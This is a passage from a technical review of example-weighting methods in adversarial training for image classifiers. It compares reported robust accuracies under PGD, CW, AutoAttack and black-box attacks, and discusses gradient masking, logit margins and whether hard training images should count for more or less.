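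Hitaj and colleagues explain that scaling restores gradients that GAIRAT's weights had hidden, but they didn't measure the gradients. The cross-entropy gradient suggests a more specific explanation. Each wrong class's logit contributes to this gradient in proportion to that class's probability. PGD ignores the gradient's overall size, so scaling matters only because it changes these probabilities, and with them how much each wrong class influences the direction of the attack.

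In a hypothetical ten-class problem, one image has nearly equal logits of 1.0 for the true class, 0.8 for the next-highest class and 0.3 for each of the other eight. A second image has logits of 6 for the true class, 2 for the next-highest class and 0 for each of the other eight.

| | Nearly equal, $\alpha = 1$ | Nearly equal, $\alpha = 10$ | Far apart, $\alpha = 1$ | Far apart, $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
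| True class | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.96 | $1 - 4 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Closest rival | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Other eight classes together | 0.69 | 0.006 | 0.02 | $7 \times 10^{-26}$ |
| Rival's share of the wrong-class probability | 17% | 95% | 48% | 100% |

The attack only has to close a gap of 0.2 between the true class and its rival to fool the network on the first image. Ordinary PGD gives the eight other classes 83% of the weight on wrong classes. With $\alpha = 10$, the rival receives 95% of that weight, which makes the attack almost the same as CW. GAIRAT's 43.9% is indeed close to the 44.6% that Gao and colleagues measured under CW on the same architecture.

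On the second image, scaling pushes the true-class probability so close to 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. Croce and Hein fixed this problem by dividing the logits. Multiplying the logits fixes the opposite problem, in which they are too similar.

More PGD steps don't strengthen an attack much when the step direction is poor. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 steps with a very small step size barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. Kanai and colleagues repeated the scaling test and found that accuracy tended to fall with larger $\alpha$ for both GAIRAT and MAIL, so the problem isn't limited to methods that weight examples by counting attack steps.

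### The schemes side by side

Fakorede and colleagues compared the schemes using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in their 2023 paper on VIR. The fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.

| Training method | Natural | PGD-100 | CW | FMN | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.12% | 51.58% | 51.75% | 48.92% | 47.92% |
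| MART | 80.32% | 54.03% | 49.29% | 49.82% | 47.61% |
| GAIRAT | 83.33% | 54.91% | 40.95% | 38.62% | 32.89% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.32% | 55.25% | 48.88% | 46.83% | 44.22% |
| VIR-AT | 84.59% | 56.42% | 52.18% | 50.56% | 48.21% |
| TRADES | 83.56% | 52.07% | 52.26% | 49.74% | 48.32% |
| VIR-TRADES | 82.03% | 54.86% | 53.11% | 51.95% | 51.03% |

Under PGD-100, every weighted scheme beats standard training. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT goes from 3.3 points ahead to 15.0 behind, MAIL-AT from 3.7 ahead to 3.7 behind, and MART from 2.5 ahead to about level. VIR-TRADES is the only weighted scheme that keeps a clear lead over its own baseline.

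The MAIL-AT results may not come from a new test. The PGD-100 and AutoAttack figures match those in the 2021 MAIL paper to two decimal places, including on the larger network, even though the 2021 paper used WRN-32-10 and this one used WRN-34-10.

GAIRAT also does poorly on other datasets. On SVHN, it beats standard adversarial training under PGD-100 (61.4% vs. 54.7%) but does worse under AutoAttack (37.3% vs. 45.9%). On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it does worse even under PGD, by 2.8 and 6.8 points.

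MART's results are more mixed. On SVHN under AutoAttack, Fakorede and colleagues found it 2.6 points behind standard training, while Kanai and colleagues found it 1.3 points ahead. Kanai and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with a larger radius than they used in training. On CIFAR-10 with their ResNet-18 variant, MART was 1.1 points behind standard training at the usual 8/255 but a point ahead at 12/255 (29.6% against 28.6%). GAIRAT and MAIL remained far behind, at about 19% and 20%.

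### Black-box attacks and gradient masking

A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, plus the gradients, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If a black-box attack fools a network on more images than PGD does, PGD has missed some adversarial examples.

Fakorede and colleagues ran this comparison on WRN-34-10, allowing Square Attack 5,000 queries per image.

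| Training method | PGD-100 | Square | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 54.45% | 60.12% | 61.05% |
| MART | 56.45% | 58.72% | 58.93% |
| GAIRAT | 57.09% | 51.97% | 52.15% |
| MAIL-AT | 58.86% | 58.34% | 59.24% |

The black-box attacks are about six points weaker than PGD against standard training, as expected, but five points stronger against GAIRAT. Kanai and colleagues found an even larger difference on their ResNet-18 variant. GAIRAT's accuracy was 62.0% under PGD-100 but 47.4% under SPSA, and MAIL's was 55.0% and 49.1%. Standard training had 52.5% under PGD-100 and 56.8% under SPSA, well above both methods under SPSA.

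Kanai and colleagues conclude that the weighted schemes gain robustness by obscuring gradients, and Fakorede and colleagues suspect the same of GAIRAT. But only the gradient of the cross-entropy seems to mislead the attacker. CW also follows gradients, and it lowered GAIRAT's accuracy on the larger network to 45.0%, further than either black-box attack did, so gradients must still be useful to an attacker.

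The black-box results may also partly reflect the choice of loss. Square Attack minimizes the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score, and SPSA usually does the same. Running SPSA with cross-entropy loss would show how much of its success comes from avoiding gradients and how much from using a better loss.

Measurements of gradient size are evidence for this narrower kind of masking. Kanai and colleagues found that GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest cross-entropy gradients of all the methods they tested, although the gradients of the individual logits were larger than in standard training. The cross-entropy gradient depends on the difference between the true logit's gradient and a weighted average of the other logits' gradients. If these two are similar, they mostly cancel, so the loss hardly changes as the image changes, even while one wrong class's logit approaches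 the true class's logit.

### Neglected easy images

Fakorede and colleagues think GAIRAT and MAIL fail because they give easy images too little weight. Even if the network now classifies an image correctly under attack, it still needs some training on that image to keep doing so as it changes.

Entropy-weighted adversarial training (EWAT), a 2021 method, gives extra weight to images whose adversarial predictions are spread over many classes. It multiplies each loss by $1 + w$, so no image falls below its normal weight. In Kanai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, EWAT had 48.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for standard adversarial training. It avoided the large drops in accuracy seen with GAIRAT and MAIL, but it also gained nothing under PGD. On SVHN it was two points ahead of standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

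For the GAIRAT network in those tests, Kanai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3, which gives images that survive up to seven of the ten checks at least 88% of the maximum raw weight. Only the safest images lose nearly all their weight, with raw values of 0.12 at κ = 9 and 0.02 at κ = 10. The network still had only 37.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, which suggests that neglecting the safest images can do serious harm even when the harder ones have similar weights.

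Neglecting easy images can't by itself explain the size of GAIRAT's loss. VIR-AT without its weight floor also gives them almost no weight, yet it scored only 0.6 points below equal weighting under AutoAttack. Normalization may explain the difference. GAIRAT and MAIL keep the average weight at 1, so they give hard images much more influence on the network than VIR does.

### Small logit margins

Kanai and colleagues looked for the damage inside the network. Suppose the true class leads its closest rival by a logit margin $m$, and that the two logits can change by at most $L_y$ and $L_k$ per unit of L-infinity distance. An attacker with radius $\epsilon$ can't reverse their order if

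$$m > (L_y + L_k)\,\epsilon.$$

If both limits are 10, the margin must exceed $20 \times 8/255$, or about 0.63. A margin of 4 is then safe, but a margin of 0.3 might not be.

For CIFAR-10, the table compares the final average margin on adversarial training examples with the best checkpoint's AutoAttack accuracy. SOVR, the paper's own method, replaces cross-entropy with the one-vs-the-rest loss on hard images.

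| Training method | Margin, ResNet-18 variant | AutoAttack | Margin, WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 3.66 | 48.0% | 6.96 | 51.9% |
| MART | 3.46 | 46.9% | 5.65 | 50.4% |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 37.7% | 0.72 | 41.8% |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 39.6% | 0.20 | 43.3% |
| EWAT | 2.25 | 48.2% | 5.69 | 51.6% |
| SOVR | 4.34 | 49.4% | 8.56 | 53.1% |

GAIRAT and MAIL have by far the smallest margins and the lowest accuracy, but average margins don't predict robustness precisely. MAIL is more robust than GAIRAT despite having smaller margins, and EWAT matches standard training on the smaller network even though its margins are much smaller. A margin also means little without the limits $L_y$ and $L_k$, because dividing all the logits by ten would shrink every margin tenfold without making the network easier to fool.

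Kanai and colleagues therefore also compared each image's margin with the gradients of its logits, a test that such rescaling doesn't affect. Most of the weighted schemes left more images with margins too small for their gradients than standard training did, while SOVR left fewer. Methods with many such test images had low accuracy under AutoAttack. These counts are estimates, because the gradients at a single point can understate how much a logit changes across the ball.

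Neglect of images with tiny weights probably causes their small margins, so the two are not rival explanations. Training does little to widen these margins. As the logits get closer, the cross-entropy also becomes less useful for guiding PGD, as in the softmax example. The same weights can therefore make a network easier to fool and make PGD worse at finding its weaknesses.

SOVR shows the opposite pattern to GAIRAT. On the ResNet-18 variant, it scores 1.6 points below standard training under PGD-100 but above it by 1.5 points under CW, 0.9 under SPSA and 1.4 under AutoAttack. It also gains under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10 (1.2 points), SVHN (2.9) and CIFAR-100 (0.6).

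The one-vs-the-rest loss is never smaller than cross-entropy, and for random logits it is about four times as large. Kanai and colleagues multiplied it by 0.4 on CIFAR-10 to keep the hard images from having too much influence. When they applied the loss to every image, margins in actual training were 1.6 to 1.9 times those from cross-entropy, close to the factor of two they had predicted from theory. As they applied it to a larger share of images, margins kept growing, but so did the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when they applied it to the hardest 40% of images.

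SOVR can also be combined with TRADES, where it replaces the cross-entropy on clean images. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4 to 1.4 points on the three datasets. With a million generated training images and a WRN-28-10, SOVR reached 60.9%, compared with 59.3% for standard training and 60.1% for TRADES. These gains support the idea of widening margins, but Kanai and colleagues tuned SOVR's settings for each dataset and took the settings for GAIRAT and MAIL from the published code.

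### Imbalanced gradients

An attack on the logit margin can also fail when one part of the margin dominates the attack's direction, as Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Imbalanced Gradients*. To increase $z_k - z_y$, the rival class's logit minus the true class's, the attack follows a gradient that is the sum of two parts, which may point in opposite directions.

Suppose an input is a single number, and increasing it by one unit lowers the true logit by 3 and the rival's by 1. The gap between them narrows by 2, so the attack increases the input. But the true logit may stop falling while it is still larger than the rival's. Decreasing the input would have raised the rival's logit and might eventually have put it ahead, but the attack doesn't try this because the larger change in the true logit determines its direction.

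Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack runs for 100 steps. For the first 20, it only raises the rival class's logit or only lowers the true class's, alternating between the two across restarts. For the remaining steps, it attacks the full margin between them. The adversarial interpolation defence kept 73% accuracy under both PGD and CW, but 45% under margin decomposition.

One cause is label smoothing, which trains a network on labels that give some probability to the wrong classes. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but barely changed accuracy under the margin decomposition attack, which went from 44.7% to 44.5%.

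Ma and colleagues tested only one of the four weighting schemes, MART. Its accuracy fell from 55.8% under PGD to 51.5% under margin decomposition, a drop of 4.3 points, compared with 2.2 for TRADES. Imbalanced gradients may therefore explain part of MART's apparent advantage under PGD.

Imbalanced gradients are less likely to be the main cause of GAIRAT's losses. Against the four defences with the most imbalanced gradients, CW was no better than PGD, and SPSA fooled the networks on fewer images than PGD. GAIRAT, by contrast, loses much of its accuracy under both CW and SPSA. It loses another eight points between CW and AutoAttack, about twice as much as standard training, so imbalance could still play a smaller part.

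Ma and colleagues also built an ensemble that replaces two of AutoAttack's four attacks with versions of margin decomposition. Fakorede and colleagues ran it on their ResNet-18 networks, and no method's accuracy was more than 0.2 points lower than under AutoAttack. The newer ensemble was therefore barely stronger than AutoAttack against these schemes.

Black-box tests are less reliable on networks with imbalanced gradients. SPSA fooled the adversarial interpolation network on 24.8% of images, but on 40.3% when Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with the same two-stage loss. So a network that withstands ordinary SPSA, as MART did in its original paper, may be weaker than it appears.

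### Weights fitted to one attack

Gao and colleagues turned their own explanation, that an image can be safe from PGD but not from CW, into a repair. Locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT) attacks each image with both PGD and CW and trains on both results. The weight for each is

$$\omega = 2\sqrt{1 - V},$$

where $V$ is the true-class probability for the PGD example and the probability margin for the CW example. If an image's two weights add up to less than 0.1, a third term makes up the difference so that training doesn't skip the image.

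The ablation on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 adds these parts one at a time:

| Training examples and weights | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, equal weights | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| PGD, weighted | 52.66% | 49.20% | 47.72% |
| CW, weighted | 50.57% | 51.13% | 47.81% |
| Both, weighted | 53.52% | 50.71% | 47.80% |
| Both, with a minimum weight through the clean loss | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |
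| Both, with a minimum weight through the PGD loss | 53.33% | 50.60% | 48.90% |

The first three rows are the best support for Gao and colleagues' explanation. Weighted training on either attack improves accuracy under that attack, but lowers it under the other and by about 0.8 points under AutoAttack. However, the third row changes both the training attack and the weights, and there is no equally weighted CW baseline to separate their effects. GAIRAT's earlier failure under CW, even when it trained on CW examples, also counts against this explanation.

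Training on both attacks alone doesn't improve accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy improves only when the minimum weight is also used, which fits the idea that the damage comes from neglecting easy images. It is strange that the minimum matters so much, though, because the formula, taken literally, applies it only when the true-class probability stays above about 0.999 under both attacks, which should be rare in an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

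LRAT still favours hard images, but much more mildly than GAIRAT does. Gao and colleagues describe their method as weighting examples within each image's pair, not across images, but the two weights can have a different total for each image. An image with $V$ values of 0.95 and 0.90 gets a total of 1.1, while one with 0.1 and −0.7 gets 4.5.

The repair prevents the large losses but adds little robustness. Under AutoAttack, LRAT is within 0.2 points of equal weights on ResNet-18, WRN-32-10 and SVHN. With the TRADES loss on ResNet-18, it reaches 48.2%, within 0.1 points of TRADES itself. GAIR-TRADES reaches only 35.3% there, although its 60.9% under PGD is the highest. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is minor and recommend training against several different attacks.

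### The 59% result with extra data

Extra training images labelled by another network explain most of GAIR-RST's 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, a result in the GAIRAT paper that seems to contradict these failures. GAIR-RST adds example weights to RST, which uses the same kind of extra data and scored 59.56% when Ma and colleagues measured it. TRADES, on which RST is based, scored 52.54% without the extra data, although on a different network.

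GAIR-RST also avoids the likely cause of GAIRAT's failure by giving every image the same total weight and training against CW as well as PGD.

GAIRAT's 0.11-point lead over RST may not be real either. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, lists RST at 59.53% and marks GAIRAT's entry as using a radius of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. When Kanai and colleagues tested TRADES on WRN-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.9% to 34.8% as the radius grew from 8/255 to 12/255, or about 4.5 points per 1/255. At that rate, the smaller radius would raise GAIRAT's accuracy by about 0.4 points, which is more than its lead.

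### Example weighting on RobustBench

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. It aims to report the best known robust accuracy for each model, according to a December 2024 copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A later attack can therefore lower a model's score, which makes the ranking more reliable than the figures in the original papers. RobustBench was still inviting researchers to submit stronger attacks in a June 2026 copy.

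*Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, includes an older copy of the CIFAR-10 ranking. GAIRAT's WRN-28-10 is in 31st place, directly above RST. A much smaller ResNet-18 variant is two places below GAIRAT. More training data, in the form of 100 million generated images, brought it to 58.50%, within about a point of GAIRAT. This copy doesn't show whether the benchmark's leading models in 2026 weight their training examples.

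## Whether hard examples should count for more or less

MART, GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR are all based on the idea that hard images should have more influence on training. Hyungyu Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026). In their experiments, the hardest training images made networks less robust, and reducing the influence of those images helped.

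Their difficulty score counts how often the network misclassifies an unperturbed training image over the first 90 epochs. The score identifies images that the network keeps getting wrong, whereas clean confidence and margins describe an image at one moment of training.

### Removing the hardest and the easiest images

Lee and colleagues removed 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained a WRN-28-10 on the rest. They measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack (A³), a faster alternative to AutoAttack.

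| Training images | Natural | A³ |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered natural accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the easiest images lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points. This is some evidence against the view that easy images need little weight, although removing them also increased the share of hard images in the training set.

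In a finer sweep, they trained on all the images until epoch 90, just before the first cut in the learning rate, and then removed up to 35%. Robust accuracy rose until they had removed the hardest 20%, then started to fall. Removing the hardest 10% raised accuracy under A³ by 0.8 points at a perturbation radius of 8/255 and 0.7 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 at 2/255.

The paper uses logistic regression to explain the role of the radius. In that model, an example at distance $d$ from the boundary has an influence on the parameters roughly proportional to $1-\sigma(d)$. A hard example at distance 1 would have an influence of 0.27, and an easy one at distance 4 would have 0.02. An attack that moves both one unit closer raises these values to 0.50 and 0.05. The gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.45, but the ratio shrinks from about 15 to 11. Attacks can therefore reduce the relative differences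 between images, as the GAIRAT paper argues, and still increase the absolute influence of the hard ones.

The hardest 10,000 images were almost useless for adversarial training on their own. Ordinary training on them gave 77.6% natural accuracy, close to the 78.5% from the easiest 10,000. Adversarial training on the easiest images gave 39.56% accuracy under A³, but on the hardest it gave only 8.68%, less than the 10% a network would score by always predicting the same class. Hard images may still help alongside easier ones, which is how every weighting scheme uses them.

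### Images that networks can only memorize

The network reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images when they were in the training set, but got almost none of them right under attack when they weren't. It kept substantial robust accuracy on the easiest 5,000 even when it hadn't trained on them.

Part of this contrast comes from the way Lee and colleagues chose the images. If a network misclassifies an image for most of 90 epochs while training on it, it will hardly classify the image correctly without that training. A better test of what the images teach is to give them wrong labels. In separate runs, the researchers either assigned random labels to the hardest 5,000 or removed them. These are the results at the end of training:

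| Hardest 5,000 images | Natural | A³ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Giving these images correct labels instead of random ones raised natural accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Most of the 2.7-point gain from removing the images comes from reduced robust overfitting. Removing the same share of images gained only 0.8 points in the earlier comparison, where overfitting had not lowered the baseline. The up-weighting schemes also looked better at the last checkpoint than at the best one, so their gains may partly come from reduced overfitting too.

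Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found similar evidence for CIFAR-100 in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*. They used a memorization value, which is the increase in the probability that a network classifies an image correctly when that image is included in its training set. They called images with a value above 0.15 atypical, which covered about 40% of CIFAR-100's training images.

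A WRN-28-10 learned to classify nearly all of these atypical images correctly under PGD. During training, its natural accuracy on related test images rose to about 40%, but its accuracy on them under PGD stayed near 10%. Memorizing atypical images thus helped the network recognize similar images only when they were not attacked.

Adversarial training on atypical images also lowered accuracy on typical ones. With ResNet-18, adding all the atypical images to a training set of typical ones lowered natural accuracy on typical test images from 92% to 85%, and accuracy under PGD from 52% to 44%. These figures come from the last epochs, so they include robust overfitting. Xu and colleagues found no such harm in ordinary training. They attribute the harm in adversarial training to images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network that learns to call this image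 a plate may then confuse real apples with plates.

### A model with memorization features

Lee and colleagues formalize their explanation with a two-class problem in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. An image has three kinds of feature:

- a robust feature with mean $\eta y$, too large for an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ to reverse;
- many non-robust features with mean $\beta\eta y$, where $\beta\eta < \epsilon < \eta$, so the attacker can reverse them;
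- a memorization feature, which stands for details that identify a particular training image.

Normal images have no memorization feature. Hard images have one instead of a robust feature, and this memorization feature acts like a robust one during training but like a non-robust one on new images.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier on $m$ normal and $n$ hard images puts no weight on the non-robust features. The weights on the other two are

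$$w_{\text{robust}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{memorization}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}.$$

Each additional hard training image moves weight towards a feature that fails on new images. According to the theorems, adding hard images lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard new images. Natural accuracy falls on normal images but rises on hard ones, which matches the trade-off in the pruning experiment.

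Most of this follows from the definitions. In this model, the network can't learn robustness from hard images because they have no robust feature, and what it memorizes fails on new images by assumption. The experiments make these assumptions plausible for the most extreme images, but real images probably vary continuously.

The theorems also need the classifier to have a nonzero bias $b$. Robust accuracy on new normal images is

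$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(\eta-\epsilon+c) + \Phi(\eta-\epsilon-c)\big], \qquad c = \frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m},$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If $b = 0$, then $c = 0$ and the number of hard images has no effect at all. The two classes are mirror images of each other, so a bias of zero would be the natural choice. Even with $\eta = 2$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, adding 10,000 hard images to 40,000 normal ones lowers this accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The case against hard images therefore depends on the experiments much more than on the theorems.

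### Difficulty-proportional label smoothing

Removing images requires a cutoff, and the best one depends on the dataset and the radius. Lee and colleagues instead soften the labels of hard images, a method they call difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS). They rescale the error counts from the first 90 epochs to a score $s$ between 0 and 1. With $C$ classes, the network's target probabilities are then

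$$t_y = 1-(1-\lambda)\,s, \qquad t_k = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,s}{C-1} \quad \text{for } k \ne y.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting for CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps its ordinary label. The hardest image has a target of 0.5 for its true class and about 0.056 for each of the other nine.

Softening a label is different from lowering a weight. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - t_k$ for a softened label with targets $t_k$, and $w(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y])$ for an ordinary label with weight $w$. Training with a softened label stops raising the true class's probability once it reaches its target of, say, 0.5, whereas training with a small weight keeps raising it towards 1, only more slowly. A network that trains long enough may therefore still memorize an image with a small weight.

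The comparison below includes both approaches and uniform smoothing, which softens every label by about as much as DPLS does on average. All results are for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Treatment | Natural | PGD | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 56.18% | 52.56% |
| Uniform label smoothing | 86.96% | 57.20% | 51.99% |
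| Lower weights for harder images | 86.10% | 57.32% | 53.20% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 58.43% | 54.03% |

Lowering the weights of hard images gained 1.4 points under the stronger attack. GAIRAT and MAIL raise those weights instead, and both usually lost accuracy under AutoAttack. DPLS, which concentrates smoothing on hard images, gained 2.2 points with almost no loss of natural accuracy. Uniform smoothing gained only 0.2 points, so most of the benefit comes from concentrating the smoothing.

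The theoretical argument for making the smoothing proportional to difficulty is weaker. The objective in the proof is linear in the smoothing factors, and each factor can vary only within a fixed range, so the optimum lies at the ends of the range. That would mean full labels for some images and uninformative labels for the rest, which is closer to removing hard images than to smoothing them gradually.

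DPLS also raised accuracy under A³ by 1.1 points with TRADES, by 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and by 1.6 on STL-10. It gained 1.0 point under RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class. But on SVHN, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD and only from 35.2% to 42.0% under A³. Lee and colleagues note that this resembles gradient masking, so methods that restrain hard images can also inflate accuracy under PGD.

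Adding DPLS to MART raised its accuracy under A³ from 52.19% to 53.18%. The gain was smaller when MART itself supplied the difficulty scores (52.84%) than when a TRADES model did (53.20%). The researchers suggest that MART's extra weight on some images may distort its error counts. MART's weighted KL term can thus be combined with softer labels, although even this version was less accurate than plain TRADES (54.08%).

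DPLS gives hard images softer labels, yet it helped most on the classes that adversarial training protects least. It raised accuracy under A³ from 36.0% to 39.4% on the five hardest CIFAR-10 classes, and from 67.6% to 68.7% on the other five.

### Hard images and robust overfitting

Two earlier studies linked hard images to robust overfitting, using different measures of difficulty. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked images by the share of epochs in which the network classified them correctly under attack. They averaged the rankings from ten runs and found that rankings agreed well across training methods and architectures. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, scored each image by its average adversarial loss over all epochs.

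Both found that training on easy images almost eliminated robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers from each class. Robust test accuracy did not decline with the easiest images, declined with a random selection, and was very poor with the hardest. On the full dataset, the network fitted the easy images first. Later, as the loss on the hard images began to fall quickly, robust test error rose.

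This is hard to reconcile with the GAIRAT paper's claim that an excess of easy images causes robust overfitting. If that were the whole explanation, a training set of only easy images should overfit most. But the two accounts may partly describe the same event. Once the model memorizes a hard image, that image withstands the attack, so GAIRAT's step count classes it as easy. A growing majority of apparently easy images could therefore result from memorization rather than cause overfitting.

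Liu and colleagues also estimated an upper limit on how quickly each trained network's output can change with its input. At a radius of 8/255, the limit was 39 times as high for the network trained on the hardest images as for the one trained on the easiest. Such limits can be far above the true values, but the difference is consistent with the idea that a network must bend its decision boundary sharply to fit hard images under attack.

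Reducing overfitting doesn't necessarily improve a network's best checkpoint. Dong and colleagues used early stopping and AutoAttack to compare training on all of CIFAR-10 with training on the easiest 80%. With ResNet-18, dropping the hardest 20% raised robust accuracy only from 48.12% to 48.24% for plain adversarial training, and from 48.18% to 49.35% for TRADES. Natural accuracy fell by 1.7 and 3.6 points, respectively. They could remove up to 40% of CIFAR-10, hardest first, before robust accuracy fell by a full point. Many hard images therefore seem nearly useless for robustness, but these results don't show that they are harmful.

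Removing the hardest 20% of images helped less as the network grew, and it made WRN-34-10 worse. This partly supports the idea that limited capacity is the problem, but small networks benefited from dropping hard images rather than emphasizing them.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous images

Label noise is the clearest danger of giving hard images more weight. An image with a wrong label usually has low clean confidence, a negative margin and a step count of zero, so it gets a large weight under all these scores.

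In a hypothetical batch of 100 images, two are mislabelled and have an adversarial margin of −0.9, 38 are moderately hard with a margin of −0.2, and 60 are easy with a margin of 0.3. The two mislabelled images get 2% of the total weight under equal weighting, 4% under MAIL-TRADES, and 52% under MAIL-AT, whose weighting function is much steeper.

Wrong labels are probably too rare in the standard datasets to explain all the harm from hard images. Liu and colleagues found some mislabelled images among the hardest in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but Dong and colleagues inspected their own hardest images and concluded that most were ambiguous rather than mislabelled. At twice the usual radius, an attack could give these images recognizable features of another class. Training the network to keep the original label on an image altered this way may have much the same effect as a wrong label.

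### Giving less weight to high losses

Liu and colleagues turned their finding into a weighting scheme by multiplying each image's loss by the true-class probability under attack, $p_y(x')$. This changes an image's influence on the logits from $1-p_y(x')$ to

$$p_y(x')\,\big(1-p_y(x')\big),$$

which is largest at a probability of 0.5 and close to zero at both ends. An image with a probability of 0.01 loses 99% of its influence. The scheme therefore emphasizes moderately hard images while largely ignoring the easiest and the hardest.

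The weighting raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 44.48% to 46.15% in fast adversarial training, using a method that reuses each image's perturbation from the previous epoch. Softening the labels with a running average of the network's own predictions gave 51.17%, so changing the labels was again much more effective than changing the weights.

The weighting scheme failed when Lee and colleagues tried it in standard adversarial training. Natural accuracy fell to 25.9%, and accuracy under A³ to 21.9%. A likely reason is that when the network gives an image's true class a very low probability, the image loses nearly all its influence, so training does little to correct the mistake. Lee and colleagues' weights based on clean errors from the first 90 epochs didn't have this problem, perhaps because the network had already learned most of the images by then.

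A more recent method reduces the weight of high-loss images for a different reason. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) aim to make a network classify an image correctly under most random perturbations rather than under the worst one. They generate perturbations with a noisy attack that is biased towards high losses, then weight each loss $f$ by $e^{-cf}$. In theory, this weight exactly cancels the attack's bias, so with enough samples for each image, the method would be equivalent to training on random noise.

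In practice, they generate one perturbation per image and use the weight $e^{-\beta f}$ to compare different images. They suggest $\beta = 0.001$, which makes the weights almost equal. An image with a loss of 10, which corresponds to a true-class probability of about 0.00005, still gets 99% of the maximum weight.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the full method raised accuracy under the largest random perturbations from PGD training's 77.0% to 80.6%, but lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 32.5%. Without the weights, the method scored 32.2% under PGD, so the drop came from the noisy attack. When Zhang and colleagues added their weights to PGD training, accuracy under PGD rose by a point in one of four comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell by more than a point in two. The weights were so close to equal that these results are weak evidence on whether hard images should count for less.

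### The case for extra weight

Wang, Liu and colleagues give the largest weights to misclassified images because an attack can already fool the network on them. A successful attack shows that the network fails on an image, but not whether training can fix the failure. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the network learns the hardest images only by memorizing them.

A better reply from supporters of extra weight is that the scores measure different things. MAIL recomputes its margin for every batch, so an image with a negative margin may be one that the network hasn't learned yet, and it will lose its extra weight once the network improves. A count of errors over 90 epochs identifies images that the network never learned. Evidence against these persistently hard images therefore doesn't necessarily apply to every image that MAIL or MART emphasizes.

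MART's subset experiment doesn't contradict the pruning results either, because its unperturbed images stayed in the training set.

Supporters can also point to which loss term carries the weight. MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES kept some of their gains under AutoAttack, and both put the extra weight on a KL term, whose target is the network's own clean prediction instead of the true label. Dong and colleagues argue that this target makes TRADES put less pressure on hard images, and they compare the effect to removing those images. Liu and colleagues added a KL term to help the network avoid fitting hard labels. Extra weight on the KL term can therefore resemble softer labels in some ways, while extra weight on cross-entropy pushes the network to memorize.

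### Moderately hard and hardest images

The two sides disagree less if moderately hard images are the most useful. In Lee and colleagues' sweep, removing the hardest fifth of images helped, but removing more did not. Gui and colleagues' fast-training experiment supports this too, since only the very hardest images did harm. These results suggest a weight that rises with difficulty and then falls for the hardest images.

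Of the four schemes, only VIR can lower the weight of the hardest images in this way. This may partly explain why its full weight did not reduce accuracy under AutoAttack, while weighting by clean confidence alone did.

### Early and late in training

GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR all start unequal weighting at about the first cut in the learning rate, after which networks begin to memorize hard images. Lee and colleagues intervene at almost the same point but in the opposite direction.

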